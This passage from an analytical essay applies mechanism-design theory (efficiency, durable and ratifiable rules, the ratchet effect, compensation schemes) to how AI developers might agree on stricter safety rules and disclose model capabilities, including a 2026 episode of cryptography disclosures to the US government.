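The failed vote makes it unclear what it means to call the revision good. A *decision rule*, in Holmstrom and Myerson's sense, specifies an outcome for each combination of types. For A and B, it determines when the stricter rules replace the current ones. A decision rule is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. With private information, this definition is incomplete in two ways.

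There are six concepts of efficiency, which combine three stages at which to measure how well off people are (ex ante, interim or ex post) with two sets of alternatives. The *classical* version of efficiency compares a decision rule with every conceivable alternative, and the *incentive* version compares it only with those that are incentive compatible.

The choice matters in the example. The table gives expected gains per developer under four decision rules.

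| When the stricter rules apply | Ex ante | High, interim | Low, interim | Incentive compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only if both are Low (the result of the vote) | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Only if the two are equal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Always | 2 | −1 | 5 | Yes |

Applying the stricter rules in every case is plainly best ex ante, but at the interim stage it is no longer better for everyone, since a High developer prefers any of the other three options. Applying the rules only when the developers are equal looks like a fair compromise and is efficient in the classical sense at the interim stage. But no one can carry it out on the developers' word, because a Low developer would expect 3.5 by claiming to be High and only 1.5 by telling the truth.

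The result of the vote fails even the ex post test, the easiest classical test to pass. An alternative beats a decision rule ex post only if it is at least as good for everyone in all four combinations of types. Here, one such alternative also applies the stricter rules when both developers are High and changes nothing else.

Applying the stricter rules in every case meets all six standards, but a High developer still votes against it. A decision rule is efficient if no alternative is better for everyone. A developer with a veto, however, accepts a revision only if it is better for itself than the current rules, given its type. An efficient revision may not pass that test for every type. Whether the parties reach agreement before or after they learn their private information therefore matters a great deal, and Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) compares the two cases.

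Private information does not always rule out an efficient deal that everyone will accept. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers two players with a range of possible agreements, where neither knows how well the other would do without one. In that model, some mechanism is always both efficient and acceptable. A and B, by contrast, can only accept or reject a single text.

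Not all economists accept the list of six as it stands. According to *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* (Čopič, 2017), Holmstrom and Myerson themselves rejected the ex post incentive version. They reasoned that nobody can lie about types once they are all public, so the classical standard is the right one. Čopič replies that a decision rule that could never have worked is not a real alternative, however good its results would look afterwards. For example, it would be unfair to criticise the vote for falling short of the rule that applies only to equal developers, unless somebody had a way to find out the developers' types.

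Interim incentive efficiency is the most useful version of efficiency for judging whether informed parties could agree on a change, because it is tied to common knowledge. An incentive-compatible decision rule is interim incentive efficient exactly when there is no commonly known event in which every type would prefer some other incentive-compatible rule. If there were such an event, the parties could switch to the other rule whenever it occurred and keep the old one otherwise. Everyone would know which rule applied, so the switch would create no new reason to lie.

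When A and B are both High, neither of them knows it, so it cannot be common knowledge. Their only common knowledge is the four possible combinations and how likely each one is. If they are to agree on a change without either learning anything along the way, the change has to be good for both High and Low types.

### How a vote can overturn a good rule

Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the parties may unanimously reject an interim incentive-efficient rule, even though a single objection to the change would save it. This is surprising because no alternative to such a rule is better for every type, so one would expect somebody to object.

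This is possible because parties learn from the vote. A party's yes vote matters only if all the others vote yes, so it should consider only the cases in which they would. An alternative that is bad on average for some types of party may be good for them in those cases. Everyone who votes for it can then be right to do so, even though the old rule was better on average across all the possibilities.

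Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if the players would never vote unanimously to replace it, whatever their types and whichever alternative a neutral third party proposes. Evans and Reiche (2013) spell out this test in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*.

In the formal version of the vote, each party accepts or rejects the alternative and sends a message. If they all accept, the alternative determines the outcome from their messages. If anyone rejects it, the existing rule stays. Serrano and Vohra note that this simple form covers much more complicated procedures, as long as each party can veto the proposal anonymously at the start. It also makes no difference whether the parties report their types before, during or after the vote.

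In another example from Serrano and Vohra, the invitation to vote reveals the crucial information. Three traders share out their goods under a rule that is incentive compatible and interim efficient. Traders 1 and 2 each have one of two equally likely types, here called X and Y, and trader 3 has no private information. A mediator asks traders 1 and 2 for their types in confidence and, unless both say Y, invites them to vote on leaving trader 3 and dealing only with each other.

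| Types of traders 1 and 2 | Payoffs under the existing rule | Payoffs if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| X and X | 1.05 and 1.05 | 1 and 1 |
| X and Y | 0.80 and 1.09 | 0.895 and 1.0945 |
| Y and X | 1.09 and 0.80 | 1.0945 and 0.895 |
| Y and Y | 5 and 5 | No vote |

An X trader always receives the invitation, so it learns nothing from it. It votes yes because it gets an average of 0.925 under the existing rule and 0.9475 if the two leave. A Y trader gets 5 if the other is also Y, and would never risk that for a gain of less than 0.005. But the mediator calls a vote only if at least one of them is X, so a Y trader that receives an invitation knows that the other is X. It also votes yes, because it can no longer get the 5.

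Neither type wants to deceive the mediator, though an X trader only slightly prefers to be honest. It would gain 0.0945 by posing as Y if the other trader was X, but if the other was Y, the mediator would not call a vote and the X trader would lose 0.095.

Traders 1 and 2 would have kept the existing rule in an ordinary vote, but they overturn it here because the mediator chooses when to ask them. Trader 3 has no say and ends up with only the goods it started with, which it does not value at all. Something similar could happen in AI policy if an official spoke to several companies in confidence and then invited two of them to a meeting. Each could infer something about the other from the meeting being held.

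If A and B's stricter rules were already in force, they would be safe from this sort of reversal. A High developer would gain 1 on average from returning to the old rules if the repeal were certain to pass. But a Low developer does better under the stricter rules against either kind of rival, so it would always vote against repeal. A High developer's vote for repeal could therefore matter only if its rival was also High, and two High developers would each lose 3 under the old rules. So High developers would vote no too, and the repeal would never pass.

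No mixture of the two sets of rules would win a unanimous vote either, because a Low developer already gets the better of the two outcomes in every case and would refuse any change that sometimes took it away. So the stricter rules are durable, even though A and B would adopt them only a quarter of the time. The old rules are not durable, because two Low developers would vote to replace them. The rules A and B end up with therefore depend heavily on which rules were in place first.

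Holmstrom and Myerson prove that some rules are both efficient and durable. A special case helps show why. Suppose each party's payoff depends only on its own type, and one party, which always has a single favourite outcome, decides everything. This arrangement is durable because the decider will veto any change that might affect the result. It is efficient because nobody else can gain without making the decider worse off. The theorem also covers payoffs as interdependent as A's and B's. But as the special case shows, an efficient and durable rule can be grossly unfair.

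### How well the assumptions fit AI

These results depend on assumptions that AI developers only partly meet. One is that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and that these beliefs are common knowledge. Observers of AI disagree even when they read the same document, as the conflicting accounts of Anthropic's Model 2 showed. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing gives rivals a common reference point, but it has a wide range of uncertainty and covers only one company.

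Differences in belief can change the vote. If A is High and thinks B is High with probability 3/4, A would expect to gain 1 from a revision that every type accepted. But if B, when High, thinks A is High with probability only 1/2, B will vote no. That blocks the revision however optimistic A is, so A has to take it into account.

Čopič avoids the problem by looking for decision rules that work whatever people believe. Honesty must be each party's best choice for every possible combination of the others' types, not just on average. Such rules do not require anyone to agree on probabilities, but in both of Čopič's main examples, the best of them sometimes choose an outcome with less total value than another available one.

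The theory also assumes that none of the parties makes the proposal. Serrano and Vohra insist on this because a proposal from one of them would signal something about that party's private information. In the example, a Low developer expects to gain 5 from the revision and a High developer expects to lose 1. If A proposed it, B would suspect that A was Low, and a High B would be even more determined to refuse.

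Critics of Amodei's pacing proposal drew the opposite conclusion, suspecting that Anthropic was ahead and wanted rules that would keep it there. In both cases, rivals have reason to look for the proposer's advantage before they consider the proposal's merits.

A government or an international body could make the proposal instead. It would have no models of its own to protect, but it would not be neutral in the sense the theory requires if it had private information about enforcement. An outside expert panel with no enforcement power might come closer to being neutral. But the panel would have to learn enough about unreleased models to draft a sensible rule, and then it would no longer be uninformed.

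The assumption that fits AI oversight worst is that the outcome binds everyone. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, argue that the standard theory makes too many agreements look possible because it assumes people can make unreasonable commitments. They discuss a contract that obliges the parties to pay an outsider a large sum if they renegotiate it. Because the outsider gets nothing if they keep to the contract, he may agree to cancel it for a small fee. The penalty deters renegotiation only if the outsider would refuse such an offer.

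AI companies have even weaker ways to commit themselves, since the White House accord is not legally binding and they can rewrite their own safety frameworks. If a court found that a pacing agreement broke antitrust law, the companies could not realistically ask it to enforce the agreement. A company that expects it can leave has less to fear from voting yes, so more companies may sign, but each has less reason to believe that the others will keep to the terms.

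Commitment also affects whether parties report honestly. Evans and Reiche consider a regulator that sets terms for two parties, one of whom has private information, but cannot stop them from renegotiating. The informed party reports first, and the other can then propose new terms. An honest report would let the other party claim all the remaining gains. A developer might fear a similar outcome if it told a government exactly how capable its models were.

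Evans and Reiche find that this need not ruin the agreement. In their equilibrium, the informed party picks at random from reports below its true type. This leaves the other party too unsure to do better than offer the original terms again. The informed party then accepts what it would have chosen if the terms had been binding from the start. This result holds for a large class of decision rules, but only one party in the model has private information, whereas A and B both do.

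Finally, in Holmstrom and Myerson's model, voters can veto a proposal anonymously, and Serrano and Vohra assume that the existing rule works as before after a failed vote. Refusals in AI policy are usually public, as when Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. After a failed vote on pacing, the companies would go back to competing under the current rules, but each would have a new opinion about why its rivals had voted no.

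## What does a refusal or an admission reveal?

The calculations so far have valued a failed vote at zero. But if B concludes that A voted no because it is High, B may change its plans, which could make the current rules worth more or less to A than before the vote.

### The ratification game

Cramton and Palfrey model this with a two-stage ratification game. In the first stage, the players vote on a mechanism that an outsider with no private information has proposed. Like A and B's vote, this one must be unanimous. If anyone refuses, the players move to a status quo game, in which each chooses its actions based on what it now believes about whoever refused.

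In some settings these beliefs make no difference. For example, a buyer and a seller who cannot agree may simply not trade, whatever they think of each other. But competing firms set their output partly by guessing each other's costs, and AI developers likewise decide how fast to train partly by guessing each other's progress.

It is hard to say what the others should believe after an unexpected veto. Cramton and Palfrey suppose that the others look for a group of types that would gain by refusing. They find the usual assumption, that the others learn nothing, implausible. The group is a *credible veto set* if, when the others respond as if the vetoer belonged to it, every type in the group does at least as well by vetoing as under the proposal, and every type outside it does at least as well under the proposal as by vetoing. The others' belief is then correct, because the types they suspect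 are the ones that want to refuse.

A proposal is *ratifiable* unless some player has at least one credible veto set and every such set includes a type that strictly gains from a veto, rather than only types that are indifferent between accepting and refusing.

### When a veto helps and when it hurts

In Cramton and Palfrey's main example, two firms consider forming a cartel. Each privately knows its production cost per unit, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In the cartel, the firm with the lower cost would produce the monopoly output, the other would produce nothing, and they would split the revenue in a way that makes it worthwhile to report costs honestly. If nobody learned anything from a veto, a firm would join whatever its cost. A firm with a cost of 0.22 gains least from joining, but it still expects a profit of 0.0999 in the cartel, compared with 0.093 under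 competition.

But low-cost firms gain least from the cartel, so a firm whose partner refuses will suspect that the partner's costs are low. It will then expect the partner to produce a lot, and will cut its own expected output from about 0.17 to 0.11. This cut raises the profit of a refusing firm with a cost of 0.22 to about 0.112, more than it would earn in the cartel. High-cost firms still prefer the cartel, so the suspicion is justified. The only credible veto set consists of firms with costs from 0 to 0.444, and the cartel is not ratifiable.

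A veto can also hurt the player who casts it. Suppose either a buyer or a seller can reject a proposed deal, but they go to arbitration only if both agree to pay for it. The arbitrator learns what the object is worth to each and splits any gain equally. A seller who rejects the deal appears to value the object highly. The buyer then expects little gain from arbitration and may refuse to pay for it, so the seller has reason to accept terms that would otherwise be too low.

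Some rules can pass only because a veto reveals information about the firm that casts it. Cramton and Palfrey consider a rule that forbids two competing firms from producing less than a small minimum. A firm with costs so high that it would produce very little would lose its small profit under the rule, so it would veto the rule if its rival learned nothing from the veto. But the rival would take the veto as a sign of high costs and expand production, which would eliminate the same profit. The rule is therefore ratifiable, although it fails the standard participation constraint.

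These results depend on what the other firm infers from an unexpected veto. A looser test from game theory, the intuitive criterion, rules out only the belief that the vetoer is a type that could not possibly gain. The other firm could then assume that the vetoer's cost is 0.562, the highest that passes this test, and keep its own output high enough to make the veto unprofitable, so the cartel would survive. Cramton and Palfrey object that a firm with that cost would not want to veto if its rival held that belief.

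### What A's refusal would do

Return to A and B, and suppose everyone reads a veto as a sign that the vetoer is High. If all types accept the revision, a High developer expects to lose 1 and a Low developer expects to gain 5. The High developer's choice then depends on what a veto would bring:

| Response to a veto | Payoff to a High vetoer | Payoff if all types accept | High's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
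| Nobody changes their plans | 0 | −1 | Refuse |
| The rival backs off | +2 | −1 | Refuse |
| The rival speeds up or the regulator investigates | −2 | −1 | Accept |

If the rival backs off after a veto, High alone is a credible veto set. A High developer would veto the revision because it gets 2 from a veto and −1 from the revision. A Low developer would accept, since the revision gives it 5 and posing as High by vetoing would give it only 2. The revision is therefore not ratifiable. To win over a High developer, its drafters would have to make it worth 3 more to that developer, compared with 1 more in the simple vote, where a veto changes nothing.

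If a veto costs the vetoer 2, a High developer would rather accept the revision and lose 1. A Low developer has even less reason to refuse, so no credible veto set remains and the revision is ratifiable. If it passes in every case, the developers' expected joint gain is 4, compared with 1.5 in the original vote.

Ratifiability does not guarantee that result. Suppose that after a veto, each developer that voted no gets a payoff of −2 and any developer that voted yes gets 0. If a High rival votes yes with probability p, a High developer expects 1.5p − 2.5 from voting yes and −2 from voting no, so it votes yes only if p is above 1/3. If two High developers each expect the other to vote no, both will vote no, even though doing so carries a penalty.

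A regulator also could not cite a High developer's acceptance as evidence that the revision was good for the developer. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) traces the case for unanimity to Buchanan and Tullock, who argued that it ensures that every change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But here a High developer accepts rules that it expects to leave it worse off than the current ones, because refusing would expose it.

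It is hard to predict whether a rival would back off or speed up. Its response has to be in its own interest, so an empty threat to race would not deter a veto. In the cartel, a firm cuts production when it expects the other to produce more. An AI developer that thinks it is hopelessly behind might also cut back and turn to cheaper products, but one that thinks it is a few months behind might borrow heavily to catch up.

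Governments could react violently to a refusal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how other states might react if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. If they feared for their survival, they might take preventive action, even at some risk of nuclear war. A state that refused a pacing treaty could raise the same fear by seeming confident of a lead.

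Both rivals and the regulator may react to a veto. Suppose it leads a rival to back off, which raises the vetoer's payoff by 2, and leads the regulator to open an investigation, which lowers the vetoer's payoff by 4. The net effect is −2, so a High developer accepts the revision. A regulator with enough discretion could therefore win a unanimous vote without improving the revision, as long as developers believed it would find a refusal worth investigating.

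### Refusing in order to get a better offer

Cramton and Palfrey assume that the parties do not negotiate another deal after a veto. Real negotiators often do, and this gives them another reason to refuse. In Piazolo and Vanberg's model, a proposer has one unit of money to win the votes of two responders. Each responder privately knows how much it would get if the talks broke down. If the first proposal fails, either the talks end immediately or the proposer makes one last offer.

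Under unanimity, a responder that rejects certain first offers seems to need a larger concession and gets a better second offer. Responders therefore hold out, and the talks can fail even though an agreement would always create more value than a breakdown. If the proposer needs only one of the two votes, holding out usually backfires, because the proposer can turn to the other responder.

If a pacing agreement would collapse without one large developer, that developer may refuse at first only to get better terms. Google and Meta had less to gain by holding out over the Paris Call, which went ahead without them.

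Outsiders should also be careful about inferring capability from a refusal. A High developer in the example would refuse only to protect its lead, but a real company might refuse because its lawyers dislike the wording or it does not want to offend a government that opposes the agreement. When there are more such explanations, rivals learn less from a veto and change their plans less. The vetoer's payoff then moves back towards zero, and at zero a High developer refuses.

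### Why admitting ability can be costly

A developer can also reveal its type by admitting it. Economists who study regulation have long worried that firms will hold back because showing what they can do would bring harder targets later. They call this the *ratchet effect*. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites studies from as early as 1931 that documented workers restricting their output, and notes that companies often adjust a salesperson's quota based on past sales.

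A two-year version of the example, again with invented figures, illustrates the incentive. This year a regulator asks developers for evidence of what their internal models can do. Only a High developer can produce evidence of High capability, and one that does so receives a benefit worth 2, such as help securing its model weights. Next year the regulator will impose a special duty on any developer it knows to be High. The duty lowers that developer's payoff by 5, the same amount a leader loses under the revision. Developers value a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff this year.

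A High developer that discloses expects

2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5.

If the developer conceals its model and the regulator does not find out, the developer gets 0, so it conceals. It would disclose only if the regulator offered a benefit of more than 4.5 this year, or if the developer believed that the chance of the regulator imposing the duty after a disclosure was less than 44% (2 divided by 4.5).

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, make the same comparison for a firm in a planned economy. A productive firm that poses as an unproductive one gives up some profit this year in return for easier terms next year. Productive firms always conceal their productivity if the sacrifice is small enough and always reveal it if the sacrifice is large enough. In between, they conceal it some of the time, because concealment is most profitable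 when few firms do it. The planner then treats low output as a sign of low productivity and sets generous terms.

The planner can respond by paying more for output in the first year than it would in a one-off relationship, so that a firm loses more income by hiding how productive it is. Freixas and colleagues also find cases in which the planner should set terms so hard that an unproductive firm shuts down, because a productive firm then can't get an easier target by posing as an unproductive one. The equivalent in AI would be to abolish lighter rules for less capable developers, and small companies would then face stricter rules because the regulator lacks information about large ones.

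With more than two types, full honesty is even harder to obtain. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a firm whose efficiency can take any value within a range and a regulator that resets the terms after seeing the firm's first-year costs. They prove that no first-year scheme can lead every type to reveal itself. A firm that slightly understates its efficiency loses almost nothing this year, because its choice is still close to the best one for it, but its gain next year is proportional to the understatement. A small understatement is therefore always tempting. For example, understating efficiency by 0.1 might lose the firm 0.01 this year and gain it 0.1 next year.

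Firms can still sort themselves into bands by type, with every firm in a band choosing the same cost level. In one version of the model, these levels must be far enough apart that a firm will not drop to the next one just to get easier terms later. The more weight firms give to the future, the wider the gaps must be. This is an argument for a few widely spaced capability thresholds in AI rules, rather than duties that rise with every point on an index. A developer just above a threshold would still be tempted to understate its position, but most developers would have less to gain from small distortions.

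### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

An episode made public in December 2026 shows how quickly an admission can lead to a request for restraint. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to the companies, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

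On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, urged a faster move to those standards. Its warning followed private disclosures from AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress. The Trump administration had then reportedly asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

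Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, and they defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

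The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. If that is right, a pause reduces safety as well as speed, because defenders learn of weaknesses later.

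None of this is evidence that the companies concealed anything. They say they came forward, and in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described other attacks. They also had reasons to disclose that are missing from the two-period example. Their own systems needed the new encryption, and each company had to consider that it would gain little by staying silent if a rival found and reported the same weaknesses. But outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, because they are withholding the exact timeline.

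The ratchet effect depends on what developers now expect to happen after the next disclosure. A request to pause one narrow line of research is a mild consequence, especially if a company can decline it. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that has never been through this process may find it hard to predict the consequences of an admission, and may assume the worst.

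### When can a regulator promise not to use what it learns?

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could bind itself would offer the firm the same terms in both years and ignore what it learned in the first. The firm then couldn't get better terms in the second year by hiding its efficiency in the first. But once the firm has revealed its efficiency, the regulator would do better by changing the terms, and the firm knows this from the start.

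Officials can avoid keeping such a promise in several ways. Freixas and colleagues note that a planner can change its terms at its own discretion, and that a successor may not feel bound by them. A detailed promise is also hard to write, because it has to specify how the regulator will respond to information that nobody has yet. Laffont and Tirole add that one administration cannot bind the next. A frontier model may well still be in use after the official who promised its developer lenient treatment has left office.

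Patell and Guest find similar problems with a much larger promise, an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One way to make it credible is to *tie hands*, which means ensuring that the government would lose something by breaking the promise. The loss has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain, and a government's aims may change as its power grows. By the same reasoning, a regulator that risks only its reputation may keep its word about a minor capability but not about one that could cause a catastrophe. Developers would then trust the promise least for the dangerous capabilities that the public most needs them to disclose.

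A law would bind the government more firmly than an official's statement. A legislature could direct disclosures to an agency that has no power to make or enforce rules, and forbid that agency to share them. But an amnesty that only spared companies from fines would not remove the ratchet effect, because a High developer fears tighter rules in the future.

Competition between employers or jurisdictions can also restrain a regulator. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, trace the ratchet effect to the state's power as the only employer of managers. When managers can leave for a sizeable private sector, the state's promises to those who stay become more credible. A developer that could move its work to another country would have similar leverage over its regulator, but it could also threaten to leave in order to resist rules it ought to follow.

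Complete restraint may not be necessary. Laffont and Tirole cite a model by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator promises only to treat the firm fairly in the second period, the firm promises to stay, and the firm can then afford to be honest. An AI regulator could promise, for instance, that any new rules prompted by a disclosure would apply to every developer. Suppose that evidence of a High model allowed it to impose the stricter revision on both A and B next year, without their consent, but no special duty on the developer that came forward. If A is High and expects B to stay silent, disclosure is now worth

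2 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.1,

so A discloses. If A is confident that B would disclose if it were High, however, A does better to wait. Should B turn out to be High, B's disclosure brings in the rules and A gains 3 without saying anything. Should B be Low, the current rules stay and A keeps its lead. Silence is then worth 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 1.35. In the symmetric equilibrium, a High developer discloses about 81% of the time, whereas under the special duty it never did. The European Commission has not tied its hands in this way, since it can classify a single model as a systemic risk.

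If the regulator makes a stronger promise, never to restrict a developer because of what it discloses, the loss in safety depends on what the regulator would have found out anyway. Suppose that the special duty on a High developer prevents harm worth 4 to the public, and that knowing about the model is worth a further w because officials can warn potential victims and prepare defences. Without the promise, a High developer conceals its model and the regulator discovers it with probability d, so the public's expected benefit is d(4 + w). With the promise, the regulator always learns of the model but cannot impose the duty, so the public gets w. The promise is worth making only if w is greater than 4d/(1 − d).

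If the regulator would discover one hidden model in four, w has to be more than about 1.3, and if it would discover half of them, w has to be more than 4. Once d rises above 5/9, a High developer discloses even without the promise, because it will probably face the duty anyway and disclosing brings it the benefit of 2. Beyond that point, the public loses the full 4 because of the promise, and the regulator gets no information it would not have received without it.

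## Can payments or exemptions buy honest agreement?

A High developer votes against the stricter revision because it expects to lose 1 from it, whereas a Low developer expects to gain 5. Money or something else of value could make up for High's loss, but only the developer knows its type. Whoever provides the compensation must therefore rely on what developers report, and a Low developer has an incentive to claim to be High to receive it.

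### The revelation principle

Parties can arrange payments in countless ways, from sealed bids to months of haggling. Because of the revelation principle, economists need to check only those in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) sketches the proof. A mediator asks each party in confidence for its type, works out what that type would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its behaviour in the original procedure, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

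In the sale where the price is halfway between the reported values, Myerson finds an equilibrium in which eager traders claim to be reluctant 60% of the time. Two eager traders then make a deal with probability 0.64, and an eager and a reluctant one with probability 0.4. A mediator could ask for honest reports and apply those probabilities directly. Nobody would have a reason to lie, because the probabilities already account for the bluffing. In the same way, A and B's plain vote is equivalent to asking both for their types and adopting the revision only if both say Low.

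The reports must stay confidential until everyone has made one. In Myerson's best plan for the sale, a seller who values the object at $0 gets $50 by reporting honestly when the buyer is eager. If the seller already knew that the buyer was eager, the seller could expect $66.67 by claiming a value of $80. With payments between A and B, a party that knew the other's report in advance could likewise gain by lying.

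### Why honesty has a price

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle to study a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Each value can lie anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap, so either person might value the object more. They proved that no mechanism can meet four conditions at once:

- The object goes to whoever values it more.
- Neither trader gains by lying.
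- Every type expects to do at least as well as by staying out.
- No outsider contributes money.

The conditions clash because a party with an advantage must receive enough to stop it from misreporting. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the object always goes to whoever values it more, a buyer with value v gets it with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + d, could report v instead. It would then get the object as often as the buyer with value v and pay the same, but the object would be worth d more to it. Reporting honestly must therefore earn it about v × d more than the buyer with value v earns.

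Adding up these steps from zero gives a buyer with value v an expected profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. The same reasoning gives sellers an average of 1/6. But trade creates only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute another 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the traders do best if they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which captures about 84% of the possible gains. They can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. Because the buyer bids low and the seller asks high to get a better deal, they miss the trades that would have gained them least.

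The theorem assumes a continuous range of types, so it does not settle the case of A and B, which needs a separate calculation. In a two-type example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however rich they are. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if traders are risk-averse enough.

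### What it costs to pay A and B

Suppose that a government wants the revision to take effect in every case, and that a refusal would not change anyone's plans. It has to give a High developer at least 1. It would rather give a Low developer nothing, but because the revision goes ahead whatever the developers claim, their claims affect only the payment, and both types will make whichever claim pays more. The government therefore has to offer each developer 1, at a total cost of 2. High then expects 0 and Low expects 6.

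A Low developer would pay up to 5 for the revision, more than enough to compensate a High one. But nobody can collect that money by asking who is Low, because a Low developer would claim to be High to avoid the charge.

Even without outside money, the developers can do better than the plain vote. Suppose they report their types in confidence. If their claims match, the revision takes effect. If they differ, the current rules stay and the developer that claimed High pays 2 to the other. The table shows what a developer gets from each claim when its rival is honest.

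| True type and claim | Rival is High | Rival is Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, claims High | +3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| High, claims Low | +2 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Low, claims Low | +2 | +3 | 2.5 |
| Low, claims High | +7 | −2 | 2.5 |

High prefers to tell the truth, and Low gains nothing by lying. A payment slightly above 2 would make Low strictly prefer honesty. Both types expect more than the 0 and 1.5 they get from the plain vote, and their expected joint gain rises from 1.5 to 3.

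Here the leader pays the laggard, rather than being compensated for slowing down. A High developer accepts this because the fee makes a claim to be High believable. Two High developers can then recognise each other and gain 3 each, which they could not do by talking alone. The fee has to be between 2 and 3, because Low developers lie if it is lower and High developers stay out if it is higher.

The developers can do slightly better still by sometimes adopting the revision when their claims differ. Let r be the probability that they do so and t the payment from the High claimant to the Low one. A Low developer is honest if

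t ≥ 2 − 2r,

and a High developer takes part if

t ≤ 3 − 5r.

Both conditions can hold only if r is at most 1/3. At r = 1/3, the payment is 4/3. An honest Low developer now sometimes gets the revision against a High rival, so it needs a smaller payment. The joint gain is 3⅓, the most any scheme based on claims alone can achieve without outside money.

| Scheme | When the revision takes effect | High expects | Low expects | Joint gain before subsidy | Subsidy |
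|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | Both are Low | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Payment of 2 | Claims are equal | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Best balanced scheme | Claims are equal, or one time in three when they differ | 0 | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 0 |
| Subsidy of 1 each | Always | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Whether the subsidy is worth paying depends on how much the public values the revision. The best balanced scheme adopts the revision two-thirds of the time without a subsidy. A government that cared only about the public's benefit and its own budget would spend 2 to have it adopted in the remaining third of cases if the revision was worth more than 6 to the public.

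### What happens if the parties can reopen the deal

The scheme with a payment of 2 works only if the developers cannot bargain afterwards. Suppose A claims High and B claims Low. The current rules stay, A pays 2, and both now know who is ahead. B would still gain 7 from the revision and A would lose 5, for a joint gain of 2. B would therefore pay up to 7 for A's consent, and A would accept anything above 5. If they split the joint gain equally, B pays 6.

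A Low developer that expects this bargaining has a strong reason to claim to be High, because the lie earns it 7 instead of 3 against either type of rival. If it is honest, it gets 3 against a Low rival. Against a High rival, it receives 2, pays 6 and gains 7 from the revision, for a total of 3. If it claims to be High, it gets 7 against a High rival because the claims match. Against a Low rival, it pays 2, collects 6 for its consent and gains 3 from a revision it already wanted, for a total of 7.

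Lying is therefore worth 7 and honesty 3. If all developers claim High, the revision always takes effect and nobody pays anything. A developer that really is High then expects to lose 1, so it stays out and the scheme fails. The best balanced scheme has the same problem, because with the same bargaining, lying is worth 6⅓ and honesty 3⅔.

The developers could promise not to reopen the deal, but courts generally refuse to enforce such promises. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) explain this in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, quoting a 1919 American judgment: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

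Attar and colleagues propose a contract that deters renegotiation without forbidding it. In their main model, an employer cannot see how hard a worker has tried and may offer new terms before the results are in. The worker can respond by secretly triggering a coin toss that makes the original contract either better or worse for them. They accept the new offer only if the toss goes badly, which makes new offers too expensive for the employer. The messages used for this stay private during the bargaining and become verifiable only when the original contract takes effect.

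A and B would need a similar way to hide their claims until it was too late to bargain. That would be difficult, because the payment of 2 shows who claimed what, and someone can always propose another change to oversight rules. Evans and Reiche are more optimistic about agreements in which only one party has private information, but one of their conditions is that the decision must not change too steeply with that party's type. With A and B, changing a single claim can decide whether the revision happens.

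If a scheme leaves a joint gain unclaimed, the parties have a reason to renegotiate it. Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, study which outcomes can withstand many kinds of renegotiation. When each party's payoff depends only on its own private information, and that information is independent across parties, essentially the only outcomes that do so are efficient ones with payments that add up to zero. Each party's payment must also reflect, on average, how its report affects the others.

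A's and B's payoffs depend on each other's types, so that result does not apply to them directly. But only the subsidised scheme in the table leaves the developers nothing to bargain over, because the revision always takes effect and returning to the old rules would lower their combined payoff by at least 2.
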